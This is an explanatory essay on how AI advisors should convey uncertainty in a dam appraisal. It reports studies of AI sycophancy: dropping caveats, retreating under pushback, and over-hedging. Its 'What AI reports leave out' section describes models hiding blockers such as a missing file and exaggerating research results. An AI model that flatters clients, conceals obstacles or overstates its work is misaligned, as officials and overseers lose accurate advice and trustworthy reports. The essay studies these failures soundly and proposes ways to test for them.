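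Newer research shows that the placement of doubt matters as well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with AI help, compared three ways of marking it:

- Doubt marked on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them to catch its errors.
- Doubt about the answer as a whole lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.
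- Doubt marked on the relations within an answer also lowered that confidence, but people clicked fewer links and searched the web less.

Highlighting the uncertain words in a dam appraisal may therefore reassure officials when it should prompt them to check the claims. The third result is the most worrying for an approving body, because officials could treat an advisor's marking of its own doubts as a substitute for independent review. A statement of uncertainty about the whole answer looks safest, though lowering readers' confidence is useful only if the answer warrants less confidence.

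The model's own choice of words is another problem. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 expressions of doubt and the probabilities people attach to them, then used these values to score answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The words predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance in the eighth, on school mathematics. Models also tended to attach less doubt to words such as "possible" than people do.

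As a remedy, Duan and colleagues propose calculating a separate probability for each word from the model's record. If 60% of the answers that a model calls "likely" turn out to be right, "likely" from that model means about 60%. Testers could do this for forecasts of construction costs, but not for river flow decades ahead. Better wording also can't correct an inaccurate probability, and Michael and colleagues found that models are overconfident on average.

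### What officials ask for

Officials and scientists often want different things from a statement of uncertainty. For *From scientific models to decisions*, Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 scientists and 15 decision-makers who deal with natural hazards in New Zealand. The scientists talked mostly about the sources of uncertainty, such as gaps in the data and errors that build up through a chain of models. The decision-makers wanted to know what the uncertainty meant in practice.

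Several of their requests would suit advice about a dam. One official wanted scientists to admit when they don't know and then give their best guess. Another cared more about what the model included than about a percentage, and recalled a flood map whose makers had disclosed that it left out the sea walls. A third wanted to know why the modelers had picked one option out of three. People in both groups liked scenarios, such as a best and a worst case.

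One official had pressed a scientist for a figure such as 40% or 80%, but a second official, remembering a 40% chance of another earthquake, said that such figures mean nothing without an advanced mathematics degree. An advisor can serve both by giving the number and explaining what follows from it.

One scientist said that there was "no way" to pass all of a model's uncertainty on to decision-makers, and that too much talk of doubt makes people stop believing anything. The worry is reasonable, but it leaves the modeler to decide which doubts officials hear about. The study is small, recruited participants through personal referrals, and records what officials say they want, which may differ from what they would understand best.

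### Two summaries of the invented dam

An advisor could defend nearly every phrase in the following summary, and it would still mislead:

> The dam will likely deliver substantial net benefits, estimated at $0.8 billion. There is some uncertainty about future river flow, and costs could be somewhat higher or lower. Careful management during construction will help control these risks. Approval this year would let the region benefit as early as possible.

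"Likely" has no number beside it, and readers wouldn't notice any doubt in "estimated". "Some uncertainty" may make them trust the $0.8 billion less, but they wouldn't learn from it that the dam could lose money. "Somewhat higher or lower" implies that a saving is as probable as an overrun, although most large dams have gone over budget. The summary also leaves out what officials could not undo.

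A better version takes about 150 words:

> If officials must decide now, they should approve the staged dam, not the full one. The full dam would gain about $1.5 billion if the river stays wet and lose about $0.9 billion if it turns dry. These figures include a 27% cost overrun because the full dam is likely (about a 75% chance) to exceed the sponsor's $2.0 billion budget. The staged dam would gain $0.9 billion or lose $0.2 billion. Hydrologists disagree about the river. One puts the chance that it stays wet at 25% and another at 50%, and neither estimate has a track record. The full dam becomes the better choice if that chance is above 57%, or above 82% if costs overrun by the average for past dams. If the chance is below 18%, officials should build neither. They cannot undo the construction contract, which commits the money and the valley's homes. If a study could settle the river's future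 within five years, they should wait for it before signing.

The advice comes first because officials ask for a best guess and what it means in practice. The range comes next, with each end tied to a state of the river, so readers can see that it includes both a profit and a loss. The two states also serve as best and worst cases, which officials find easy to use.

The paragraph leaves out the full dam's average gain of $0.26 billion because that average depends on the sponsor's untested odds and neither future would produce anything close to it. The drawback is that, in an experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range without a central figure lowered trust in the number, while a range around a central figure did not. The omission is still justified here because officials should place less trust in a central figure.

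The sentence about the hydrologists gives the reason for the doubt, as Budescu and colleagues recommend. It also shows why the staged dam comes out ahead, since both estimates lie between 18% and 57%. The only probability word, "likely," has its number next to it. The IPCC guidance suggests stating a risk both ways, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. If space allows, an advisor could add that the dam has a 25% chance of staying within budget.

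Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to report unlikely but irreversible outcomes, which is one reason to name the contract and the homes. The last sentence tells officials what would change the conclusion. If waiting could ruin the aquifer, that danger belongs in the same sentence.

The word "wet" in the paragraph is vague, and readers who understand it differently can disagree about the forecast. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define events as precisely as they can, so a real advisor should replace "wet" with a measured flow over a stated number of years.

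### Which doubts belong in the first sentences

Busy officials may skip long caveats, and their staff may cut them. There seems to be little direct evidence on which caveats people keep when they shorten a report, but the worry is plausible, and the finding about longer explanations suggests that extra text can even do harm. A summary should therefore mention only a few doubts, and the advisor can choose those about assumptions that would change the advice if they turned out to be wrong.

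If the staged dam would lose $0.25 billion in a dry future instead of $0.20 billion, the switching points would move from 18% and 57% to 22% and 55%. Both hydrologists' estimates would still lie between them, so the advice would not change, and the uncertainty about the loss can go in an annex. If the loss could exceed $0.30 billion, the lower switching point would rise above 25%. One hydrologist's estimate would then favor building nothing, and officials would need to read about this uncertainty in the summary.

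| Doubt | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the river stays wet | First two sentences | It decides whether the full dam gains or loses money |
| Whether to use the median or the mean overrun | Summary | It moves the upper switching point from 57% to 82% |
| A staged-dam loss of $0.25 billion in place of $0.20 billion | Annex | The advice stays the same |
| Inflation included in the 43% mean overrun | Annex | Removing it would lower the 82%, but the staged dam would still rank first at 25% and at 50% |

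The annex should contain what the IPCC guidance calls a traceable account, which describes the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence behind each finding. For the dam, it should cover the projects in the reference class, the years of river data, the assumptions behind each switching point and what the models leave out. Ministers do not need all this detail, but engineers need it to check the work.

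Some risks are too poorly understood to be given a probability but too serious to leave in an annex. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes how the IPCC's sixth assessment handled this problem for sea-level rise. The IPCC gave probabilities only for processes it understood fairly well. It presented the possible rapid loss of ice sheets separately, as low-confidence storylines that explained how it could happen. An advisor could treat a drought longer than any on record in the same way, using one sentence in the summary to say what it would do to the dam, without inventing a probability.

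The advisor can also make a caveat harder to cut by putting it in the same sentence as the number. Staff can delete a separate warning about river flow without readers noticing, but they have to rewrite the finding to remove the warning from "would gain about $1.5 billion if the river stays wet and lose about $0.9 billion if it turns dry." A determined sponsor can still quote only half of that sentence.

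A summary should make one exception to this test and mention the loss of the valley's homes even if it does not change any switching point. The calculation counts only money, and officials may not weigh a permanent loss that appears only in an annex.

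## How AI advisors drop their doubts for a client who wants a yes

A sponsor who wants a dam approved has little reason to ask an AI advisor to warn officials about a dry river in its summary. The sponsor's staff might instead ask for a short case for the full dam that the minister can present on Monday. That request is not dishonest, but the advisor may mention far fewer doubts in its answer than it would to a hydrologist who asked about the same figures. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy.

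### Where the tendency comes from

Developers train chat models partly on human approval. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

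Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strongly people prefer agreeable answers in three large collections of human choices. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this was harmless, because people were often choosing answers that agreed with correct claims. When a user's claim about a moral or personal matter was wrong, the margin was 23.4 points among public voters on the website Chatbot Arena, but slightly negative in the collection designed to capture diverse values. A developer's choice of whom to ask, and how, therefore affects how much flattery the model learns.

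Developers can also have another model score the answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The team then trained a small model with a method that compares several answers to the same prompt:

Advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / typical spread of scores in the group

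Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, even a slight preference has a large effect. Two answers that score 7.0 and 7.2 get the same advantages as two that score 2 and 9.

After 1,000 training steps, models trained on criteria that emphasized such a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on criteria that played it down. This 3-point gap, up from 0.3 points after ten steps, is still small, and the team had picked the 20 values most likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

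Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those who seemed open to it. The users were synthetic, but a sponsor who has already announced a dam would probably sound more like the first group.

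Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several forms that inappropriate agreement can take. Three of them could easily occur in advice about a dam:

- **Omission.** The advisor reports the gain in a wet future and leaves out the loss in a dry one.
- **Matching the client's certainty.** The sponsor writes that the dam will clearly pay, and the advisor drops its range and writes "clearly" too.
- **Retreat under pushback.** The advisor estimates a cost of $2.54 billion, the sponsor objects without giving a reason, and the advisor lowers the figure.

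### Caution disappears when the client asks for a plan

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether AI models leave out caution about causation. Each of six scenarios described a correlation that was too weak to show cause and effect. In one, employees wrote reports 40% faster after their company adopted AI, but the company had improved its workflow at the same time. Four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered each scenario ten times in an academic version and ten times in a practical one, for 480 trials in total. The practical version asked for management advice that the user could present at a meeting.

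Okumura counted an answer as cautious only if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause. A polite "please consider carefully" did not count. By this standard, the models were cautious in 91.7% to 100% of academic trials but only 6.7% to 18.3% of practical ones.

The wording of the practical question made a large difference. In one scenario, the question was how the company should judge the evidence, and 34 of 40 answers were cautious. In the other five, the question was a request for a recommendation or help explaining one, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and only one scenario used the more open question, so the comparison needs repeating.

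The academic prompt also included an instruction to consider causal relationships, which the practical prompt lacked, and this explains part of the gap. That hardly helps an approving body, because a sponsor's staff will rarely ask about causes either. They might tell the advisor that farm incomes are higher in districts with dams and ask how to present this to the minister. An advisor that behaved like these models would write the presentation without mentioning that the dams may not be the cause of the higher incomes.

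All six scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Nobody has shown that the drop would be as large for infrastructure, or for newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers, including its own, though Okumura checked 50 of them by hand and agreed with 90% of those scores.

### Pushback on claims that are hard to check

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give up their answers when users push back, and collected 103,939 graded replies. Each model first answered a question without a hint of the user's opinion. The user then insisted on a particular answer three times, and two other models judged whether the final reply had adopted it. The table gives the results for eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The last column gives rough equivalents for a dam.

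| What the user insisted on | Final replies that adopted it | Rough equivalent for a dam |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% | The river's measured flow last year |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue could refute | 6.4% | A subtraction error in the net value |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that took several clues to refute | 29.7% | An error deep inside a river model |
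| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% | The river's exact flow in 2070 |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% | Whether the valley's people should have to move |
| A personal choice | 77.0% | The sponsor's preferred plan |

Most concessions on hard puzzles came from models that did not know the answer. Models adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve, compared with 3.5% for puzzles they could solve. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern on medical, economic and business questions. They asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see whether the answers varied, then suggested a different answer. Models whose answers had varied switched more often, by an average of 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points depending on the subject.

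Studies disagree on whether a user's expertise makes models more likely to give in. Guo and colleagues found that models gave in more when the user seemed to be an expert and the suggestion was plausible. In tests by Yang and colleagues, appeals to authority and other fallacies worked no better than plain repetition. If expertise matters, a dam's sponsor has an advantage, because its engineers are experts and an advisor can't be sure about the river.

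Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models at maximum reasoning. On the hard puzzles, the models had adopted the user's answer in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations, and both rates fell to zero. An approving body should not expect the same for river forecasts. The puzzles contain all the information needed to solve them, so more reasoning let the models find the answers, but no amount of reasoning can reveal the river's flow in 2070. On personal choices, which have no right answer, maximum reasoning cut one model's endorsement rate from 44.2% to 25.2% but left the other's at about 90%.

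The 8.0% rate for unknowable quantities seems the closer match to a river forecast, but it may understate how often an advisor would yield to a dam's sponsor. Users in this test demanded exact values, which developers train models not to invent. A sponsor is more likely to ask the advisor to call a wet river "likely" or to drop the dry case from the summary, and neither request breaks an obvious rule. The test also counted only replies that adopted the user's answer, so it would not have counted an advisor that kept its estimate but deleted the range around it.

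The models also differed widely from one another. Two of the eight never asserted the user's value for an unknowable quantity, while Gemini-3-Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations. On contested policy, adoption ranged from 0.4% for Grok-4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An approving body therefore needs results for the advisor it uses.

An advisor can better resist a sponsor's pressure by turning parts of its forecast into claims it can check. It cannot verify that the river will stay wet, but it can calculate from the cost and benefit figures that the full dam needs a 57% chance of a wet river to beat the staged dam. If the sponsor insists that a 40% chance is enough, the advisor can refute this by showing the calculation.

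### Who applies the pressure

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested models in a job where clients often want a yes. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a company should set aside for a cost such as unpaid customer bills. In every case, the company's managers had recorded less than the audit team expected. In one, they had recorded $850,000 and the team expected about $1.95 million. After the model gave its estimate, someone told it that the figure was too high or too low, without giving a reason. Wang ran the test on 12 combinations of model and reasoning level.

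Most models resisted pressure from the client. When the company's chief financial officer (CFO) called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials. When the CFO also hinted at a future job, almost every answer from the OpenAI and Anthropic models identified the hint as a threat to the auditor's independence.

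The models were less firm with people who had no stake in the result. The partner in charge of the audit significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the 12 settings. A fellow associate and a reviewer from another firm each did so in seven.

If the body that approves a dam runs the AI advisor, the dam's sponsor resembles the CFO, whom the models resisted. If the ministry that proposes the dam runs it, the ministry's project director resembles the partner, whose opinion swayed the models. Even an approving body shouldn't rely on the models to resist the sponsor, because they have probably learned auditing's well-known independence rules, and dam appraisal may have nothing as familiar.

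Even a partial concession can change the advice. When the partner objected, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved its estimate by 24% of the gap between the managers' figure and the audit team's. It barely moved the estimate after a neutral request to confirm it. Suppose the dam advisor estimates a cost of $2.54 billion and the sponsor insists on $2.0 billion without offering new evidence. Moving 24% of the way would lower the advisor's estimate to $2.41 billion. If the staged dam's figures stay the same, the full dam becomes the better choice when the chance of a wet river exceeds 47%, rather than 57%. At the sponsor's odds of 50%, the advisor would switch its recommendation from the staged dam to the full one.

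Officials might not notice the change. When models revised an estimate after someone objected, they usually derived the new figure from the case materials and mentioned the objector in only a minority of cases. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that written reasoning usually made older models such as GPT-3.5 and o3-mini less sycophantic, but that the models sometimes used it to defend the user's view with calculation errors or one-sided arguments. A detailed justification is therefore weak evidence that the advisor reached its conclusion independently.

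### What AI reports leave out

An AI system may leave out bad news even when no client is pushing it to. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception." Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

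In a dam appraisal, the missing file might contain the river's flow during its driest decade. If the advisor fitted its model without those years and did not say so, officials would assume the forecast was based on the full record.

AI systems have also overstated their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the better of two models achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, but their write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it had measured the human method's gain. A body deciding whether to approve a new dam has no comparable measurement to check an AI advisor's claims against.

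### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules prohibit much of this behavior. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should express neither more nor less confidence than they have, and should not flatter people. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not be sycophantic and should express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. But experiments by Okumura and Wang, which included both companies' models, show that the models do not always comply.

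Both documents also deal with irreversible harm. Anthropic's lists reversibility among the factors Claude should weigh. Under OpenAI's, models acting on a user's behalf should take care with side effects that are hard to undo. These rules are mainly about harm the model might cause or assist. A model could follow them when deleting files and still write a project summary that omits the permanent flooding of a valley. An approving body that wants its advisor to flag irreversible steps should therefore include that request in the advisor's instructions.

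### Remedies inside the system

The easiest remedy is to ask a neutral question. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end began right after the user's first push, so it helps to keep the user's opinion out of the conversation from the start. They suggest asking the model to compare the candidate answers without marking a favorite. For the invented dam, officials could ask which of the three options is best and what would have to be true for each of the others to be better. Officials should also remove the sponsor's profile and earlier conversations from the advisor's memory, given how much a short profile raised agreement in some models.

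Neutral wording doesn't help when the sponsor writes the question, but an approving body can add a second pass that looks for limits the answer left out. Okumura tested a simple version of this in a separate run of 240 practical trials. The first answer lacked caution in 207 of them, and Okumura then asked the models to "reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The revised answer was cautious in 186 cases. The recovery rate ranged from 71.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT 5.5.

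The added sentence had a large effect, but it told the models which kind of doubt to look for, so a second pass on a dam would need separate questions about costs, river flow and irreversible steps. Okumura also scored only whether the caveats appeared, not whether the recommendation changed, so an advisor could add a paragraph of doubts and still recommend the full dam. The models may still have been pleasing the user by supplying the doubts the user seemed to want.

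The approving body could instead ask the advisor only to list every limitation that appears in its technical annex but not in its summary and that would change the advice. This list would be easier to verify because officials can check it against the two documents. It would miss any limitation that the advisor had left out of both.

Okumura also suggests having a separate AI system look for faults, because this critic would not have been asked to make the sponsor's case. The study did not test this. Wang warns that two AI systems that review each other may converge because one defers to the other, and that the record will show this as agreement. To reduce the risk, the approving body could give the critic the data and the neutral question but withhold the advisor's conclusion until the critic has produced its own figures.

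Wang proposes another untested instruction, which would tell the model to treat any challenge without evidence as a request for evidence. An advisor following it could still revise its estimate when given evidence. When Wang gave the models three documents that supported the managers' explanation, the average estimate moved significantly toward the managers' figure in 11 of the 12 settings.

An approving body can test a critic before relying on it. Suppose the body prepares 100 dam summaries and removes an important limitation from 20 of them. A critic that flags 90% of the faulty summaries and 10% of the sound ones raises 26 flags, 18 of them correct. A critic that flags all 100 summaries finds every fault, but 80 of its flags are false alarms, and officials would soon ignore it.

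### An advisor that hedges everything

An advisor that hedged everything would score well in most of these experiments. In each of Okumura's scenarios, the right response was to withhold judgment about the cause, so a model that always did so would have scored 100%. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, when a question had a right answer, the users always insisted on a wrong one, so a model that never changed its mind would have looked perfect. A real sponsor is sometimes right, and an advisor that rejects a correct objection makes the appraisal worse.

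In Wang's experiment, which pushed the models in both directions, some were biased toward caution, which in an audit means a larger reserve. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 raised their estimates when told they were too low but almost never reduced them when told they were too high. If a dam advisor behaved the same way, an opponent who claimed without evidence that the cost estimate was too low would have more success than a sponsor who claimed it was too high. In the audit test, such revisions seldom went beyond what the audit team had originally expected, which limits the harm.

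An advisor could also be too cautious about the invented dam. If it attached so many warnings to every option that officials built nothing, they would give up the staged dam's expected gain, which is $0.35 billion at the sponsor's odds and about $0.08 billion if the chance of a wet river is only 25%. General warnings such as "outcomes may differ from projections" also make it harder for officials to notice the warning that matters, that the full dam loses $0.94 billion if the river turns dry.

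An approving body can test for flattery and excessive caution together by giving the advisor the same file twice, once with a message from a sponsor who wants a yes and once with a message from an opponent who wants a no. Neither message offers evidence, so the full dam's switching point should be 57% both times. If it is 47% for the sponsor and 65% for the opponent, the advisor is changing its answer to suit each of them. The approving body could then add evidence to both versions, such as a signed contract that caps the full dam's cost at $2.3 billion. The switching point should fall to about 38%, whoever submits the contract.

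## Keeping sponsors from using an AI forecast as authority

Even an AI advisor that gives the sponsor and the opponent the same answer can help push a bad dam through, because the sponsor still chooses what officials see. The sponsor can run the forecast many times and show only the best result. It can announce that the full dam will gain $1.5 billion and drop the words "if the river stays wet," or hold back an unfavorable study. A minister can then tell parliament that the AI chose the dam, although people chose the questions, the data and which run to show. None of this requires a false figure, so it differs from deliberately misstating costs. An advisor cannot prevent it by refusing to yield to its users.

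### The best of 20 runs

Suppose the sponsor's analysts appraise the full dam 20 times. Each run uses a slightly different reference class, discount rate and rainfall record, and an expert could defend every one. The results average a gain of $0.26 billion, with a standard deviation of $0.5 billion. If they follow a bell curve, the best one should come out near:

Expected best = average + c × standard deviation = 0.26 + 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ $1.2 billion

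The factor c depends only on the number of runs.

| Number of runs | c | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +$0.26 billion |
| 5 | 1.16 | +$0.84 billion |
| 20 | 1.87 | +$1.19 billion |
| 100 | 2.51 | +$1.51 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +$1.88 billion |

About six of the 20 runs would show a loss, but officials would never see them. The chance that at least one run beats the sponsor's original $0.8 billion is about 95%, so a sponsor can nearly always undo the correction for cost overruns by reporting only the best run. Even a dam that loses $0.26 billion on average, with the same spread, would show a gain of about $0.67 billion in its best run.

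Selecting runs this way was expensive when each one took a modeling team weeks, but an AI advisor might finish a thousand overnight. Opponents can also select runs this way, and the worst of their 20 would show a loss of about $0.67 billion.

Officials can correct for the selection if they know how many runs there were and how widely the results varied. From a best result of $1.2 billion, they would subtract 1.87 × $0.5 billion and get about $0.26 billion. They can learn very little from a single result if they don't know how many others exist.

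### Louisiana's two forecasts

Louisiana had two forecasts for its Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, and the federal review relied on one of them. The state planned to cut a gated channel from the Mississippi and send up to 75,000 cubic feet of water a second into the Barataria Basin, where the river's mud would rebuild lost wetlands. The sponsor, the state's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA), needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers and about $3 billion, which came largely from the settlement over the 2010 BP oil spill. Construction started in 2023.

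Both forecasts came from conventional hydraulic models, not AI. The Water Institute of the Gulf built the first, known as the Delft model, and the environmental impact statement used its results. The model predicted that after 50 years the basin would have 13,400 more acres of land with the project than without it. An engineering firm, FTN Associates, built the second model to help design the channel. It predicted 4,700 to 8,000 acres, depending on how the state operated the diversion. At $3 billion, the project would cost about $224,000 an acre under the first forecast and $375,000 to $638,000 an acre under the second.

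The year-50 figures don't show how the forecasts compared before then. Restore the Mississippi River Delta, a coalition that supported the diversion, cites the official forecast of 6,263 acres after 10 years and 17,259 after 30, before the decline to 13,400 by year 50. FTN's model predicted faster land gain and then faster loss, so the two forecasts may have been closer in the early decades.

Both models had known faults. FTN's left out sea-level rise in the river, which made it underestimate the flow into the basin and probably the amount of new land. The Delft model kept the same relationship between river flow and diversion flow for 50 years, although new land and rising water in the basin would tend to reduce the diversion flow. It also assumed a small, steady flow through the channel even when the water would have run backward. Officials with both forecasts could have seen how much the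 results depended on these choices.

Lawyers working for the state saw the problem in August 2022. The Hayride's *See The Memo Which Has Blown Up The Mid-Barataria Diversion Project* reproduces their advice. The lawyers argued that the two models served different purposes, and that federal law requires agencies to study reasonably foreseeable effects, not worst cases. But they conceded in a footnote that three of FTN's four runs on land and dredging did not use a worst-case river. They recommended telling the Corps and the trustees of the oil-spill money about the results informally before the final impact statement, and handing them over formally before the decision, unless the agencies preferred another time. They warned that the Corps could suspend the permit if it discovered the results later.

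The Hayride, a partisan site, attributes the secrecy to Governor John Bel Edwards's wish to award contracts before leaving office. The lawyers never mention that in the memo, but they did fear delay and estimated that working FTN's results into the review would take one to three years.

The Corps issued the permit that December. Edwards's successor, Jeff Landry, opposed the project, and the sponsor turned against its own plan. In a letter to the Corps, CPRA (2025) wrote that the full FTN report had never reached the public or, apparently, everyone at the Corps who needed it. The Corps seems to have received a redacted version in July 2022 and the final modeling report by April 2023, months after issuing the permit. CPRA also acknowledged that there seem to have been informal conversations about the models. According to The Lens, a New Orleans news site, Edwards denies withholding anything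 and wrote that his administration had discussed the FTN model and its shortcomings with the federal agencies. Both accounts could be largely true, because a conversation can inform one official without putting the study in the record that the agency uses for its decision.

On March 31, 2025, the Corps told the state that it should have received the report earlier but that the contents would not affect the permit. But on April 25 it suspended the permit and accused the state of having "deliberately withheld" information, according to DredgeWire's *More trouble for Louisiana’s largest coastal project after Army Corps pulls permit* (2025). It also cited the state's actions, including the halt to construction that Landry's administration had ordered between those dates.

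The state and the trustees ended the project in July. CPRA's *State, Louisiana Trustee Implementation Group Announce Termination of Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Funding* (2025) blames costs, permitting concerns and litigation. The trustees had already paid out $618.52 million, according to ENR's *Restoration Pivot*. A hostile governor, rising costs and lawsuits might well have been enough to end the diversion without the undisclosed forecast, but the forecast gave opponents a technical reason to oppose the project and made the sponsor look dishonest.

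The opponents used the forecasts selectively too. Landry told the public that the diversion would have cost taxpayers over $50 million a year in dredging. The Waterways Journal's *Permit Suspended for Mid-Barataria Diversion* reports that the state was concerned about costs of up to $50 million a year in the project's later years, and Edwards replied that FTN's worst cases involved very little dredging in the first 30 years. Landry had a better point about the data. Floodlight's *Uncertainty looms over plan to save coastal Louisiana* quotes his complaint that the modeling stopped at 2018 and so missed the historic saltwater intrusions from 2022 to 2024.

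Nobody can yet say whether cancelling the Mid-Barataria diversion was a mistake. In WWNO's *Environmentalists lament, while oystermen celebrate, demise of Mid-Barataria diversion* (2025), an advocate at the National Wildlife Federation said a replacement would take at least a decade, while the coast keeps losing land. Building the diversion would also have done permanent harm, since the Corps expected three of the basin's four groups of bottlenose dolphins to become functionally extinct.

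### AI in federal environmental reviews

In Louisiana, engineers and lawyers decided which results went into the review. Federal agencies now want AI to do more of the preparation for such reviews. In his order on AI, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum claims that the technology has already streamlined some of them, and the firm Beveridge & Diamond adds that the Department of Energy, the Federal Permitting Council and the Air Force have invested in related technology. The firm also notes that agencies are cutting staff, which leaves the required "human in the loop" with less time to check each draft.

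Specialists disagree about which review tasks are suitable for AI. Nineteen experts helped the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory write the drafting tasks for its test with OpenAI, and the laboratory called the results promising. Slides from the 2026 conference of NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, list drafting full sections and automating conclusions among the "frivolous" uses of AI. They list formatting and reviewed summaries of large datasets among the meaningful ones. The presenter argues that AI relies on patterns that carry over between places, while a review has to describe a particular site. This objection seems too strict for sections that an expert will rewrite anyway, but reasonable for conclusions.

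AI errors have already reached official documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which governments had to deal with AI-generated text or references. In the United States, commenters blamed AI for errors in the administration's "Make America Healthy Again" report. Clear public cases from environmental impact statements are harder to find, perhaps because the errors are rare or because agencies don't disclose how they wrote the documents. In September, *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* (Bolster, 2026) reported that environmentalists had found a "fatal flaw" in the analysis for a federal oil and gas lease sale. People also make such errors, so the flaw is not evidence that AI was used.

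Outsiders who want to know how an agency used AI may have to request its records, and that can be slow. *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026) is a lawsuit over three requests from February that had produced no documents by May 11. The group wanted records about the funding of Freedom 250, which is linked to the country's 250th anniversary. The suit does not concern AI, but a request for an AI advisor's discarded runs could meet the same delays.

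The public has fewer chances to catch a mistake before the decision because the Interior Department completed a rule change in February 2026 that scales back public comment. Two environmental groups had sued in December 2025, arguing that the department unlawfully dropped the requirement to take comments on draft impact statements (Paul Hastings, *Environmental Groups Challenge Interior Department’s New NEPA Procedures*). Hefter's *Center For Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026) listed the case as ongoing in late February. If the department wins, it could publish AI-assisted reviews that no outsider has checked in draft.

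Courts may not stop sponsors from using an AI forecast as authority. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on environmental reviews. By March 2026, lower courts had vacated only three agency actions since that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). However, SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) cites former officials who warn that judges could overturn actions linked to AI.

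### A manifesto for modelers

In 2020, while politicians were defending pandemic policies with model results, 22 researchers published rules for using models in public decisions. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, wanted to stop modelers from claiming too much certainty and politicians from shifting responsibility onto models of their choosing. They set out five principles:

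- **Mind the assumptions.** Modelers should vary everything uncertain at the same time. When three of the researchers did this for forecasts of irrigated land, the estimates differed more than fivefold.
- **Mind the hubris.** A bigger model is not always better. The one for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain had 286 sub-models, but one key input, how long water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of about a thousand.
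- **Mind the framing.** A model reflects its makers' interests. The Army Corps used a shoreline model to justify beach projects, although the analysis could not realistically predict erosion by waves and users could easily manipulate it.
- **Mind the consequences.** A precise number can crowd out other possibilities. British modelers predicted 510,000 deaths without action against the pandemic, while their own limited analysis gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000.
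- **Mind the unknowns.** Experts should admit when no number answers the question.

The first principle greatly changes the results for the invented dam. If the sponsor varies only the cost, from $2.0 billion to $2.54 billion, and holds the benefit at its average of $2.8 billion, every run shows a gain of between $0.26 billion and $0.80 billion. If the sponsor also varies the river, the results range from a loss of $0.94 billion to a gain of $2.0 billion.

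Saltelli and others had already developed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. In an ordinary sensitivity analysis, modelers measure how much the result changes when the inputs change. An auditor also asks who wanted the model and why, which assumptions nobody has examined, whether the precision is meant to impress, and whether the model addresses the right question. A sponsor could correctly vary every cost and flow in the dam model and still never compare the dam with using less water. A sensitivity analysis would not reveal that omission, but an auditor should notice it.

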